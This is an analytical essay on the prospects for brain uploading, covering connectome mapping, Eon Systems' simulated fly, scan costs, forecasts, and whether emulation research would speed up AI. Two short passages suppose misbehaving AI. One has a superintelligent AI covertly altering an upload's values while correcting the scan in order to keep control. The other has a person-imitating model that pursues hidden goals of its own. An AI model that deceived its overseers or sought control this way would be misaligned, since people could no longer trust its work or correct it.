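Research on the worm gives optimists about uploading a reason for doubt, because biologists published its wiring in 1986 and forty years later nobody has emulated it. One reason for the delay is that a wiring map leaves out much of how neurons affect one another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on individual worm neurons and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

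Schons gives a more hopeful reason, which is that the worm is hard to record. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that no tracking program can follow. The best recordings cover only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, and only if the worm is held still. If the trouble is mostly with recording, researchers may emulate a larger animal before they emulate the worm. Both reasons are probably right, and the first applies to every animal.

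The animals most likely to be uploaded first are the fruit fly and the young zebrafish. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Modellers can now trace signals most of the way from the fly's eyes to its legs. Google's team has also released a preliminary dataset that combines the brain activity and wiring of a single zebrafish. Such datasets are rare, and modellers need them to find out how well an animal's wiring predicts its neural activity.

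Success with a fly would not carry over directly to people. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex. A modeller could therefore get a fly's feeding response right using another fly's wiring, but could not get a person's values right using another person's wiring, because those values depend heavily on what has happened to that person.

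The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The Allen Institute mentions a model of 230,000 neurons in this region, while Schons puts the figure at 50,000. Mapping is getting cheaper very quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse map could take 17 years, and that manually correcting the software that traces each neuron would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that five years and $100 million might be enough, partly because a Google program called PATHFINDER reduces human checking about 80-fold. Other researchers are less optimistic, and the MIT McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years.

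The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104. The simulation of 86 billion neurons, by a team at Fudan University in China, is much less impressive than its size suggests. It covered only five minutes of brain activity and gave each neuron five to ten times too few connections. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, and it did not capture what that author remembers or cares about.

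### What a human scan would take

Technicians would have to preserve the brain, cut it into thin sections and photograph all of it at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, which is fine enough to show individual connections. The 2026 estimates that put one upload at 20,000 chips also cover this stage, measuring the work in scope-years, or years of running one microscope.

Twenty electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so imaging one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion at present prices.

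The alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width. Connections that were too small for an ordinary light microscope then become visible. The best version so far imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain, which has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Some light microscopes already collect images 56 times as fast, though not yet at the necessary resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with the swollen tissue, one microscope would need about 16,000 years, and the cost would fall to perhaps $4 billion.

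| Method | Scope-years | Microscopes needed to finish in five years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 38,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, with faster microscopes | 16,000 | 3,200 |

Nobody has built the equipment in the last row, but if somebody does, the price will be small compared with what companies spend on AI. Expansion microscopy also lets technicians stain tissue to show particular proteins, four to six at a time, whereas electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but very little of its chemistry. If a faithful upload requires mapping twenty proteins, technicians would have to photograph the brain four or five times, and the cost would rise in proportion.

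Somebody also has to turn the photographs into a map. In the human sample, reviewers spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that pace, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Even if PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction in correction time carried over to human tissue, the work would still take nearly 4 billion hours, or a year for about two million people. Many experts expect AI to take over almost all of this work soon, which would leave the physical handling of the tissue as the slowest part of the scan.

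### Eon's fruit fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up on them, then walks on and eats. In his announcement on 8 March, Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining what the percentage measured. Millions of people saw the posts.

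Two days later, Eon Systems explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the fly's brain was a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of emulation, and others had published in 2024. Shiu and his colleagues had taken a published connectome of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections and given every neuron the same very simple behaviour. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses its built-up charge, and fires if the total passes a threshold. To set the strength of the link between two neurons, the model multiplies the number of connections between them in the connectome by a single constant, which Mineault says the researchers found by trial and error.

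Eon also used an existing body, NeuroMechFly, a published model of a fly with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. Other researchers had already trained controllers to make it walk like a real fly, and Eon modified them slightly.

Eon's own work was mainly connecting the brain model to the body. When the body touches dust or sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates which neurons fire next. The program then reads a few output neurons, including two for steering, one for forward speed and one for feeding, and passes their activity to the body's controllers, which move the legs. This cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry signals from brain to body. Eon's program uses only a few, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the movements. Eon compares the method to predicting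 what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

Eon's account supports the Carboncopies Foundation's main objection, that the body model supplied the movements. The foundation also objected that the virtual world was so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. It added that the glowing neurons in the video came from a second model, of the visual system, which other scientists had trained on a task and which did not describe any individual fly. Eon calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected what the fly did.

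*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reported that some other neuroscientists accused Eon of misleading conduct. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the new part, the link between brain and body.

About two weeks after the announcement, another group made a fly's body walk using a network based on a worm's connectome. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that the hybrid was meant to show how deep learning can mislead people who model animals. A review of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, describes how the researchers put a trainable network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, then trained it by trial and error until the legs moved correctly. Since a network based on a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk, good walking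 is no evidence that the right brain is controlling the body.

The worm experiment does not show that Eon's brain model did nothing. Eon set its links by hand rather than training them until the behaviour looked right, so the fly's wiring probably helped determine when it groomed and when it ate. Shiu's original model had also matched recordings from real flies reasonably well when the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, which shows how much a wiring map can predict even with crudely modelled neurons.

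But the model is far from an uploaded animal. It has no hunger, hormones or learning, and Andregg acknowledged that it cannot form long-term memories. Nobody has shown that it contains anything the original fly had learned. Eon's technical account is much more careful than the announcement, and in it the company warns readers not to treat the results as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

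The new map with a nerve cord has not settled the matter. In September 2026, people online used it to make virtual flies play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said the fly had over-learned one song and could not play others.

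### The two timetables

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a fly brain, or one similarly small, in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The Allen Institute also puts human emulation a few decades away.

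Eon has a much faster schedule. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse within two years, though nobody has a complete map of a mouse's brain. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* called the plan ambitious "to put it mildly". Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross expects people to start moving their minds to the cloud in five to ten years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Eon Systems' draft homepage, *Upload the Human*, gives a price of $100,000 per upload in the sixth year.

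Forecasts for AI vary widely too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

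| Forecast | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse emulation | Eon | By early 2028 |
| Fly or zebrafish emulation | Schons | 2029 to 2034 |
| AI matches the best experts in every field | Patel | By 2030 |
| Human uploading | Wissner-Gross | 2031 to 2036 |
| Mouse emulation | Schons | 2030s |
| Full automation by AI | Erdil | 2040 (median) |
| Human emulation | Schons | Late 2040s or decades later |

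Eon expects to emulate a mouse before Schons expects anyone to have a good emulation of a fly. Schons's dates deserve more weight because he has spent a year interviewing the people who do the work, while Eon needs investors. Even if Wissner-Gross is right, the first people would upload a little after Patel expects AI to match every human expert. Uploads come first only if brain emulation advances about as fast as Eon expects and AI advances more slowly than Patel expects, closer to Erdil's view.

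That combination is less likely than the wide error ranges suggest, because progress in the two fields is linked. Brain mapping depends on AI to trace neurons, and it will need more AI to work out how they behave. Emulation would lose much of this help if AI progress stalled, while rapid AI progress would speed up emulation but probably still produce superintelligent AI first. Schons doubts that AI will shorten his schedule dramatically, because the work involves dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on how fast tissue and chemicals react.

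Schons also forecasts something less than an upload. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains, so he expects the first emulations to be generic. A generic emulation might be very useful to neuroscientists, but it would not have any particular person's values, and there would be no life history to consult before trusting it.

### Why superintelligent help might still take a year

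If AI that could outdo any scientist arrived tomorrow and its developers set it to work on uploading, it could probably trace neurons, design experiments and write software very quickly, but laboratory cells would grow no faster. The 2026 estimates divide the remaining work into three stages, which mostly have to happen in order.

1. **Learn the update rules (3 to 12 months).** Scientists would grow neurons, stimulate them and measure how they change. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and there would have to be at least two, one to find the rules and one to check them.
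2. **Test the method on a mouse (2 to 4 months).** They would scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the original's. If they had missed something important, they would have to start again with another mouse.
3. **Scan a person (2 to 4 months).** Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available. Finishing the photography in three months would take about 64,000 of the fast microscopes that nobody has yet built.

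Together, these stages would take 7 to 20 months. The lower figure is for a case in which nearly everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment. A mistake in the third stage could not be undone, because scanning destroys the brain. If technicians later found that they had not recorded an important protein, that person would be lost.

Testing could take much longer, because faults in the update rules may take months to show. A team could speed up the emulated mouse, but would still have to wait for the living mice used for comparison.

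A superintelligence might find a quicker way, such as simulating the chemistry of neurons instead of growing them. Simulation currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but better algorithms could make it far cheaper. Scanning a living brain looks harder, because no known signal can carry enough detail out through the skull without damaging the tissue. We can't be certain what a superintelligence couldn't invent, but any new method would still need testing on something alive.

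In this scenario, the world already contains the AI that uploading was supposed to protect it from, even if uploads follow only a year later. People would also have to trust that AI to build the uploads. If it wanted to keep control, it could slightly alter an upload's values while correcting the scan. Humans would struggle to notice, because they have no good test of an upload's values even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

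A pause on AI development could give uploads time to arrive, but how long it had to last would depend on when it began. If governments stopped AI development before AI could do most of the neuroscience, the pause would have to last until human researchers finished the work, which on Schons's estimate means twenty years or more. If they stopped it just after that point and let scientists keep using existing AI, a year or two might be enough. A pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 93% chance of lasting eighteen months, but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years.

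The late pause looks much better on these figures, but governments would have to time it so that AI could work out how neurons learn but was not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Nobody knows whether such a point exists. An early pause avoids that risk and would also free money and talented people for brain research, though a field of 500 people would need years to train newcomers and build laboratories before it could use them well.

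### Learning a person from the outside

Some advocates hope to avoid the brain scan by training a model to imitate a person. Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a program that learns about someone by watching her and acts on its current best guess about what she wants. As it learns more, it becomes a better copy of her, until it behaves as an upload would. Until then, it would have to treat itself as unfinished and let her correct it.

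The obvious method is to record what the woman does in many situations and train a neural network to predict it. Wyeth takes seriously an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a network to an alien actress. To predict exactly what someone will say, the actress has to understand that person, but she doesn't have to be like them and may need to be smarter than they are.

The argument depends on the difference between behaving like someone and predicting them. Suppose the woman might answer a question in any of a million equally likely ways. A simulation of her brain would give one of them each time it ran. Developers train a model by rewarding it for assigning a high probability to whatever she actually said. They can't just check whether its one answer matches hers, because even a perfect simulation would match only once in a million attempts. To find those probabilities by simulation,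 the model would have to simulate her millions of times. A mind that could work them out with less computation would do better in training, and that mind might have goals of its own. It would act like her in familiar situations, but nobody could be sure what it would do in new ones.

Wyeth accepts this argument but thinks it suggests a solution. If the model's data were enough to make the woman's next action certain, simulating her once would be enough to predict it, and an alien mind would have no advantage. So he proposes giving the model recordings from her brain as well as data on her behaviour, which should make her next action much easier to predict.

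This creates a new problem, because a model with up-to-the-moment recordings could read off a decision she had already made and learn nothing about how she makes them. Wyeth would therefore use gradually older recordings during training. At first they might come from a tenth of a second before she acts, then a second before, then a minute. He would also train the model from scratch, because a large existing model might already be much cleverer than the woman, which would make it far more dangerous if the training went wrong.

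The weak point is the move to older recordings. A minute before she speaks, her words are no longer nearly certain, so the original objection applies again. Wyeth hopes that a model that began by simulating her would keep doing so as the task got harder. That is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it. He considers the outside world his biggest obstacle. If a friend might interrupt her, the model has to predict the friend too, so she would have to live in a carefully controlled environment while the model learned.

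The recordings would also be hard to get. Implanted chips usually record about 1,000 neurons at a time, or one in every 86 million in a human brain. Training from scratch makes the shortage worse. Somebody who spoke 15,000 words a day would produce about 55 million words in ten years, while developers train language models on trillions. Brain recordings would add a lot of information to each word, but it is unknown whether they could make up the difference. Wyeth's plan may need much less physical work than a scan, but nobody could carry it out next year.

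### How well do models imitate individuals now?

Researchers use existing language models to imitate particular people, which is far easier than following Wyeth's advice. They give a model an interview with someone or their answers to a long questionnaire, then ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. People don't answer consistently, so the researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. If someone repeated 80% of their answers and the model got 64% right, the model would score 0.80. The table shows the average scores.

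| Test | What the model knew | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| General Social Survey | Demographic facts only | 0.74 |
| General Social Survey | An interview | 0.83 |
| General Social Survey | An interview and survey answers | 0.86 |
| Personality questionnaire | Personal data | 0.80 |
| Economic games | Personal data | 0.66 |

A model given only a few demographic facts scored almost as well on the social survey as one given a whole interview. Most of the score therefore came from how people with similar demographics usually answer. The models did worst on the economic games, which come closest of these tests to measuring what a person would give up for someone else.

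Another test used data from more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted 56% to 57% of held-back answers exactly when given a person's full survey. First selecting the most relevant earlier answers raised this to about 62%. These figures aren't adjusted for people's inconsistency, so they can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

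A model can also score high accuracy without capturing the individual. If nearly everyone rates their own friendliness at three or four out of five, a model that always answers 3.5 will be close for nearly everyone without distinguishing one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models similarly stayed close to average answers, even for people with unusual personalities. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise concludes that giving models richer descriptions of people does not make them faithful to individuals. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than those tested.

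Even perfect scores would not show that a model shared a person's values. A man who has been married for thirty years might be able to answer almost any questionnaire as his wife would, including questions about what is right, without agreeing with her. A language model that has read a person's interviews could likewise answer as that person would without caring about the same things.

Questionnaires are least informative about the people whose uploads would be most worrying. Nobody in these studies had the power to take whatever they wanted, so the models had no examples of how any of them would behave with it. A faithful upload given that power would at least respond with a copy of the person's own brain. An imitation would have to extrapolate, perhaps from the thousands of fictional tyrants in its training data.

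## Would research on uploading make AI more dangerous?

If uploading is decades away, researchers will publish what they learn about how brains work in the meantime, and AI developers will read it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that this makes research on uploading harmful by default, although he would welcome a finished upload.

### Partial brain emulations

Benson-Tilsen's argument is about partial brain emulations, models that reproduce some of what makes a brain capable without reproducing a whole person. Such a model might never speak or think. It could be a simulation of a single neuron that stays accurate for a long time. An AI developer could copy it a billion times, connect the copies and train the network to do whatever customers will pay for. Benson-Tilsen also worries about the tools and methods for building such models, since others can use them too.

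His argument runs as follows.

1. A true upload would help enormously. It could make itself more intelligent and then perhaps stop AI from killing everyone.
2. Nobody will get there in one jump. Researchers will model small brains before large ones, and a neuron's behaviour over seconds before its behaviour over days. They will be able to build many kinds of partial emulation long before they can build an upload.
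3. AI developers can use partial emulations. They want whatever makes brains good at thinking, and it doesn't matter to them if the result is nobody in particular.
4. Most programmes will stop partway, because some features of the brain are very hard to measure or model.
5. A typical programme that makes real progress will therefore speed up AI without ever delivering an upload.

He thinks solving almost all the problems would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

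A programme that succeeds also does some harm on the way, because it has to pass through the partial stage. Suppose a programme has a 40% chance of producing partial emulations that AI developers can use, including a 5% chance of going on to produce an upload. If H is the harm from the partial emulations and B is the benefit of the upload, the programme is worthwhile only if

0.05B > 0.40H

so the upload has to do more than eight times as much good as the partial emulations do harm. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why somebody could admire the goal and still oppose the research. It also shows when they might support it. If AI developers are about to build superintelligence anyway, partial emulations make little difference and H is small. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a crash programme could make sense in some circumstances.

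He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently. He also accepts that AI has probably borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which he attributes to neuroscience's limited progress. He may be right, but AI would also have borrowed little if studying brains were of little use to it, so the history doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

One commenter thought the worry was moot because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen replied that this contradicts the case for uploading. Advocates hope that an upload could do something decisive that the companies' AI can't yet do, such as rapidly improving itself. To build such an upload, a team must at some point put that missing ability into a computer, and others could then take it. This reply is strong against anyone who wants an upload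 to win a race against AI, but weaker against someone who wants one only because it would be trustworthy.

### Earlier versions of the worry

In the 2011 talk recommending uploads as a platform for building safe AI, Salamon and Shulman listed three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. They thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could speed it up. But progress in any of the three also speeds up brain-like AI. Even someone sure that uploads should come first would have to ask whether the money would help uploads or brain-like AI more, and Salamon said she was most uncertain about this part.

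Alex Mennen, who proposed selecting uploads for intelligence, suggested being selective about which uploading research to fund. He thought better models of neurons might help people build brain-like AI, but better brain scans probably wouldn't, because the brain's wiring evolved to suit its peculiar neurons.

The writer Gwern doubted in 2020 that scans would be so harmless. Before anyone uploads a whole person, laboratories will have spent years collecting expensive data from parts of many brains, and Gwern asked what people would do with it in the meantime. AI developers might train networks to imitate the recorded activity and connections. Language models learn much about the world by predicting text, and a network that learned to predict brain activity might likewise pick up some of how people see and reason. Because the developers wouldn't need a complete scan of anyone, their AI might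 arrive years or decades before the first upload, without the safety that people expect from a copy of a particular person.

Mennen replied that this was possible but not guaranteed, and admitted that he hadn't considered training AI to imitate brain activity. Gwern's suggestion is still speculative, because nobody yet has nearly as much brain data as there is text for training language models. But if it works, AI developers could benefit from brain data without understanding it, a possibility overlooked in several of the replies to Benson-Tilsen.

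### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical and ethical constraints will probably always prevent researchers from recording individual cells throughout a human brain. Anyone who builds a human emulation will therefore have to fill gaps in the data. They suggest collecting data on both wiring and activity in small animals' brains, training models to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure, and then applying those models to larger brains. A draft web page from Eon Systems describes a similar step, in which engineers fill a map of the brain's connections with "learned neuron models".

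Benson-Tilsen objects that filling gaps this way can make an emulation more capable without making it more human. Suppose a team has scanned a woman's brain but doesn't know her update rules. The engineers put in a learning rule with thousands of adjustable settings and train it until the emulation learns new tasks as well as a person does. Many rules would pass that test, and very few would be hers. The emulation might behave exactly like her for thirty seconds, then slowly turn into somebody or something else as the substitute rule rewrote its connections.

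The team would then have a mixture of human and machine-made parts, and more training would probably make it more useful without making it more like the woman it was based on. The main reason to trust an upload is that its mind came from a person, and each invented part weakens that reason. AI developers could also use the same method to build systems that aren't based on a person at all.

How serious this is depends on what the engineers train the model to do. If they train a model neuron to match recordings of real neurons, they can measure how far it departs from biology and reduce the error. If they train the whole emulation to perform well, they may never find out how it differs from a brain. Matching recordings is safer, but it works best for fast electrical behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study of mouse cortex in which the size of a connection reliably predicted its strength,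 but a connection's current strength doesn't tell engineers how a week of experience would change it.

### Secrecy, blind copying and frozen uploads

An uploading project could try to keep its findings secret until it had finished, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that a project this large and long could avoid leaks. People change jobs and take their skills with them, and just learning that something can be done helps others do it. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the busiest time. Most would be preparing tissue or building microscopes and would know nothing useful to an AI company. A much smaller group would work out how neurons learn, but they would be the people AI companies most wanted to hire.

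Another idea is to copy the brain without trying to understand it. If somebody had a machine that could record every atom in a brain, and a computer that could simulate them all, they could make an upload and learn almost nothing about intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks no practical project could work like this. A real team would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain and simplify its models enough to run them. And anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which may be all an AI developer wants.

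A project could also leave out the update rules and so never discover how brains learn. The result would be the frozen emulation, which can hold a conversation for a minute but can't remember it. Benson-Tilsen expects this to be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

A commenter suggested running huge numbers of short-lived emulations, each doing a small part of a job and passing on the results. Benson-Tilsen was very sceptical that this could help save the world if each emulation lasted two minutes, and still sceptical at thirty. He thought five or ten hours was just about plausible and a month would probably be enough. The commenter gave better than a 20% chance that emulations lasting six months could help save the world within five years, but Benson-Tilsen thought these would be about as hard to build as emulations that lasted indefinitely.

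Those guesses don't rule out a middle course. An emulation that worked for ten hours would need the kind of learning that happens within a day, but not the changes in wiring that take weeks. Nobody knows whether such an emulation could be useful to a team of uploads while being of little use to AI developers.

### Are AI developers looking for this?

Benson-Tilsen's main example of somebody ready to exploit brain research is a company called Flourish. He says it has $500 million and quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

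News reports support the figure. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) puts the company's value at $2.5 billion and says that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. The reports describe Flourish's purpose less dramatically. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) says that the company's founder, Thomas Reardon, wants to develop energy-efficient AI. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* adds that Flourish uses neuroscience and maps of brain connections to design AI architectures.

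These descriptions are compatible with the neuroscientist's. Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. If the company learned how the brain does this and closed the whole gap, AI developers could run about 30 times as much AI on the same electricity. So Benson-Tilsen is right about the money and broadly right about the aim. But Flourish is an AI company that studies brains, and it doesn't claim to be working on uploads. Its existence shows that investors will fund a search for discoveries about the brain, but not that the search can succeed.

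The Astera Institute, his other example, is more explicit. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the same period to AI research that explores brain-inspired designs. He says the aim is to accelerate AGI that is "safe, efficient and aligned". According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the division hopes to find "fundamental algorithmic principles" in the brain, and the neuroscientists are to work closely with the AI team.

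Some supporters of emulation also want its findings to spread. Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying computational solutions found in nature so that people can use them elsewhere. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* proposes a $1 billion institution that would map brains, emulate cognition at the scale of a whole brain, and earn part of its income from commercial spinoffs. These supporters see the transfer of ideas from brains to AI as a benefit, so Benson-Tilsen is not the only one who expects it.

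### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain's drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, mostly agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at whole uploads. If he knew nothing else about such a project, he would tentatively guess that it was harmful. But he strongly supports some projects to map the brain's connections.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and he too fears that someone will work out how to run something like it on a computer. Innate drives such as hunger and the need for company come from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus. He describes it as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own specialized job, such as tracking loneliness.

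AI developers have little commercial reason to study the brain circuits behind human drives. They need a good learning algorithm, but they can train it toward any goal they choose, and a circuit for loneliness won't make their product more capable. For the same reason, Byrnes thinks they won't learn how to give AI kind motives just by making it more capable, so somebody has to study that question deliberately. If people can be kind because of how their drives work, engineers who understood those drives might be able to build an AI that is kind for similar reasons.

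He says laboratories now carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, describing three thousand would take three centuries. Researchers could use a wiring map to decide which groups to study first, although it wouldn't show which cells produce compassion.

Benson-Tilsen worries that a published map of a whole brain would include the cortex and make partial emulations easier to build. Byrnes thinks the map would add little, because tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, and much smaller studies can measure anything that repeats throughout it. A map also records a brain at only one moment, so it might show what an animal knew when it died, but not how the animal worked out something new, which would be the dangerous discovery. Byrnes also thinks emulating a brain without understanding it is hopeless. He says the fastest modern computer couldn't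 run the 1972 game Pong in real time if it had to simulate every transistor.

These are good arguments about learning the cortex's algorithm from a map, but they don't fully answer Gwern's scenario, in which developers would train on brain data without working out the algorithm. A cautious project could avoid part of the dispute by mapping the regions that produce drives and leaving most of the cortex unmapped.

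Benson-Tilsen objects more generally that people have often promised a lot of safety in return for a little acceleration of AI, with bad results. He compares choosing such projects to shopping for a used car. There may be a good one on the lot, but a buyer who can't tell which it is should go elsewhere. Byrnes agrees that the record is bad but thinks each argument should still be considered on its merits. He would accept some acceleration if the gain in safety were large enough.

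Benson-Tilsen also suspects that this research is safe only because it avoids the hard question of what happens to a very intelligent mind's values as it changes itself. Byrnes answered that nobody demands a solution to that problem before handing the world to the next generation. Benson-Tilsen replied that the next generation will be human, so people already know roughly what it will value. That is a fair distinction, but Byrnes hopes to reduce the difference by giving AI some of the drives that shape human values.

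Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, and hopes that treaties and social stigma can delay it further. He wouldn't shorten a thirty-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, though he admits these numbers are rough. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is more than twenty years away a little below one half, and considers a worldwide halt to basic research extremely unlikely. Even he doesn't expect a basic map of a human brain until around 2040, or after 2050 if funding is short, which may be too late to help with the first superintelligent AI.

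### How much faster would AI arrive?

At the 2019 Carboncopies workshop, Koene said that emulation research might reveal an insight into intelligence that AI developers would never have found otherwise. But by the end of their discussion, he and Anders Sandberg had concluded that the research need not help AI very much. Wiley explains that emulation may depend less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both consider it impractical to copy a brain without understanding its algorithms.

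One of Benson-Tilsen's commenters gave a better reason for the same conclusion. AI developers can already see every signal inside their own networks, but this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. A perfect recording of a brain might be just as hard to learn from.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* attempts a figure. Suppose neuroscience supplies a fraction f of all progress in AI, the world spends S dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience, and AGI is T years away. Neuroscience then contributes fT years of progress, and a $100 million investment pays for $100 million/(S × T) of that. Multiplying the two cancels T, so AGI arrives earlier by

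f × ($100 million / S) years

The table gives the estimates, which come from an appendix written by Claude.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (f) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central figure for f is low because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. By a generous count, neuroscience gets 20% of the credit for the major advances in the history of deep learning, about 5% for those of the past fifteen years, and almost none for those of the past five. According to the appendix, the most likely value of f is zero.

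Benson-Tilsen could object that an average doesn't capture the danger he has in mind, which is one large discovery. The appendix also covers this case. If each decade brings a 20% chance that neuroscience will supply a missing idea, and that idea would bring AGI forward by five years, f rises to 10% and the investment brings AGI forward by about two and a half days. But this estimate still assumes that emulation research is no more dangerous per dollar than other neuroscience, which Benson-Tilsen denies. If emulation research were ten times as likely to produce the missing idea, the investment would bring AGI forward by nearly a month.

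Bringing AGI forward by even a day may add more risk than uploading research removes. The same memo estimates that spending $100 million on uploading would reduce existential risk by three in a million. If each extra year of preparation before AGI lowers the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million, roughly seven times the estimated reduction. The investment would lower risk overall only if a year of preparation is worth less than about 0.14 percentage points. The memo calls the acceleration "essentially negligible", which is true compared with most things that affect AI, but the benefit is also negligible by that standard.

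### What evidence would settle it?

The most direct evidence would be an AI system that improved because its designers had used brain data. Researchers could train two systems with the same computing power and the same ordinary data, and give only one of them a design or starting point taken from brain maps or recordings. Flourish and Astera will in effect be testing this for years. Benson-Tilsen's worry will look much better founded if their designs match ordinary AI using a small fraction of the power, and weaker if they drop the neuroscience. Outsiders may not learn why a design succeeded, though, because a company would have a strong incentive to keep the reason secret.

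His argument also implies that brain models will become useful before they become faithful. Modellers could test this in flies and then mice by measuring how well a model learns new tasks and how closely it resembles the animal as they add each biological detail. If the models stayed useless until they were nearly complete, he would be wrong. He would be right if a crude model of a mouse cortex learned well after modellers enlarged it and trained it on other tasks, but they would then have built the kind of partial emulation he wants to prevent.

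Byrnes's proposal is safer to test. Researchers could map the regions behind a social drive in mice, use the map to predict which cells matter, and check the prediction by switching those cells on and off. They could then give a small AI system a reward modelled on the drive and see how it treated others in new situations. If these tests kept failing, Byrnes would lose his main reason for accepting any acceleration. Success would give funders a reason to pay for mapping the same regions in people.
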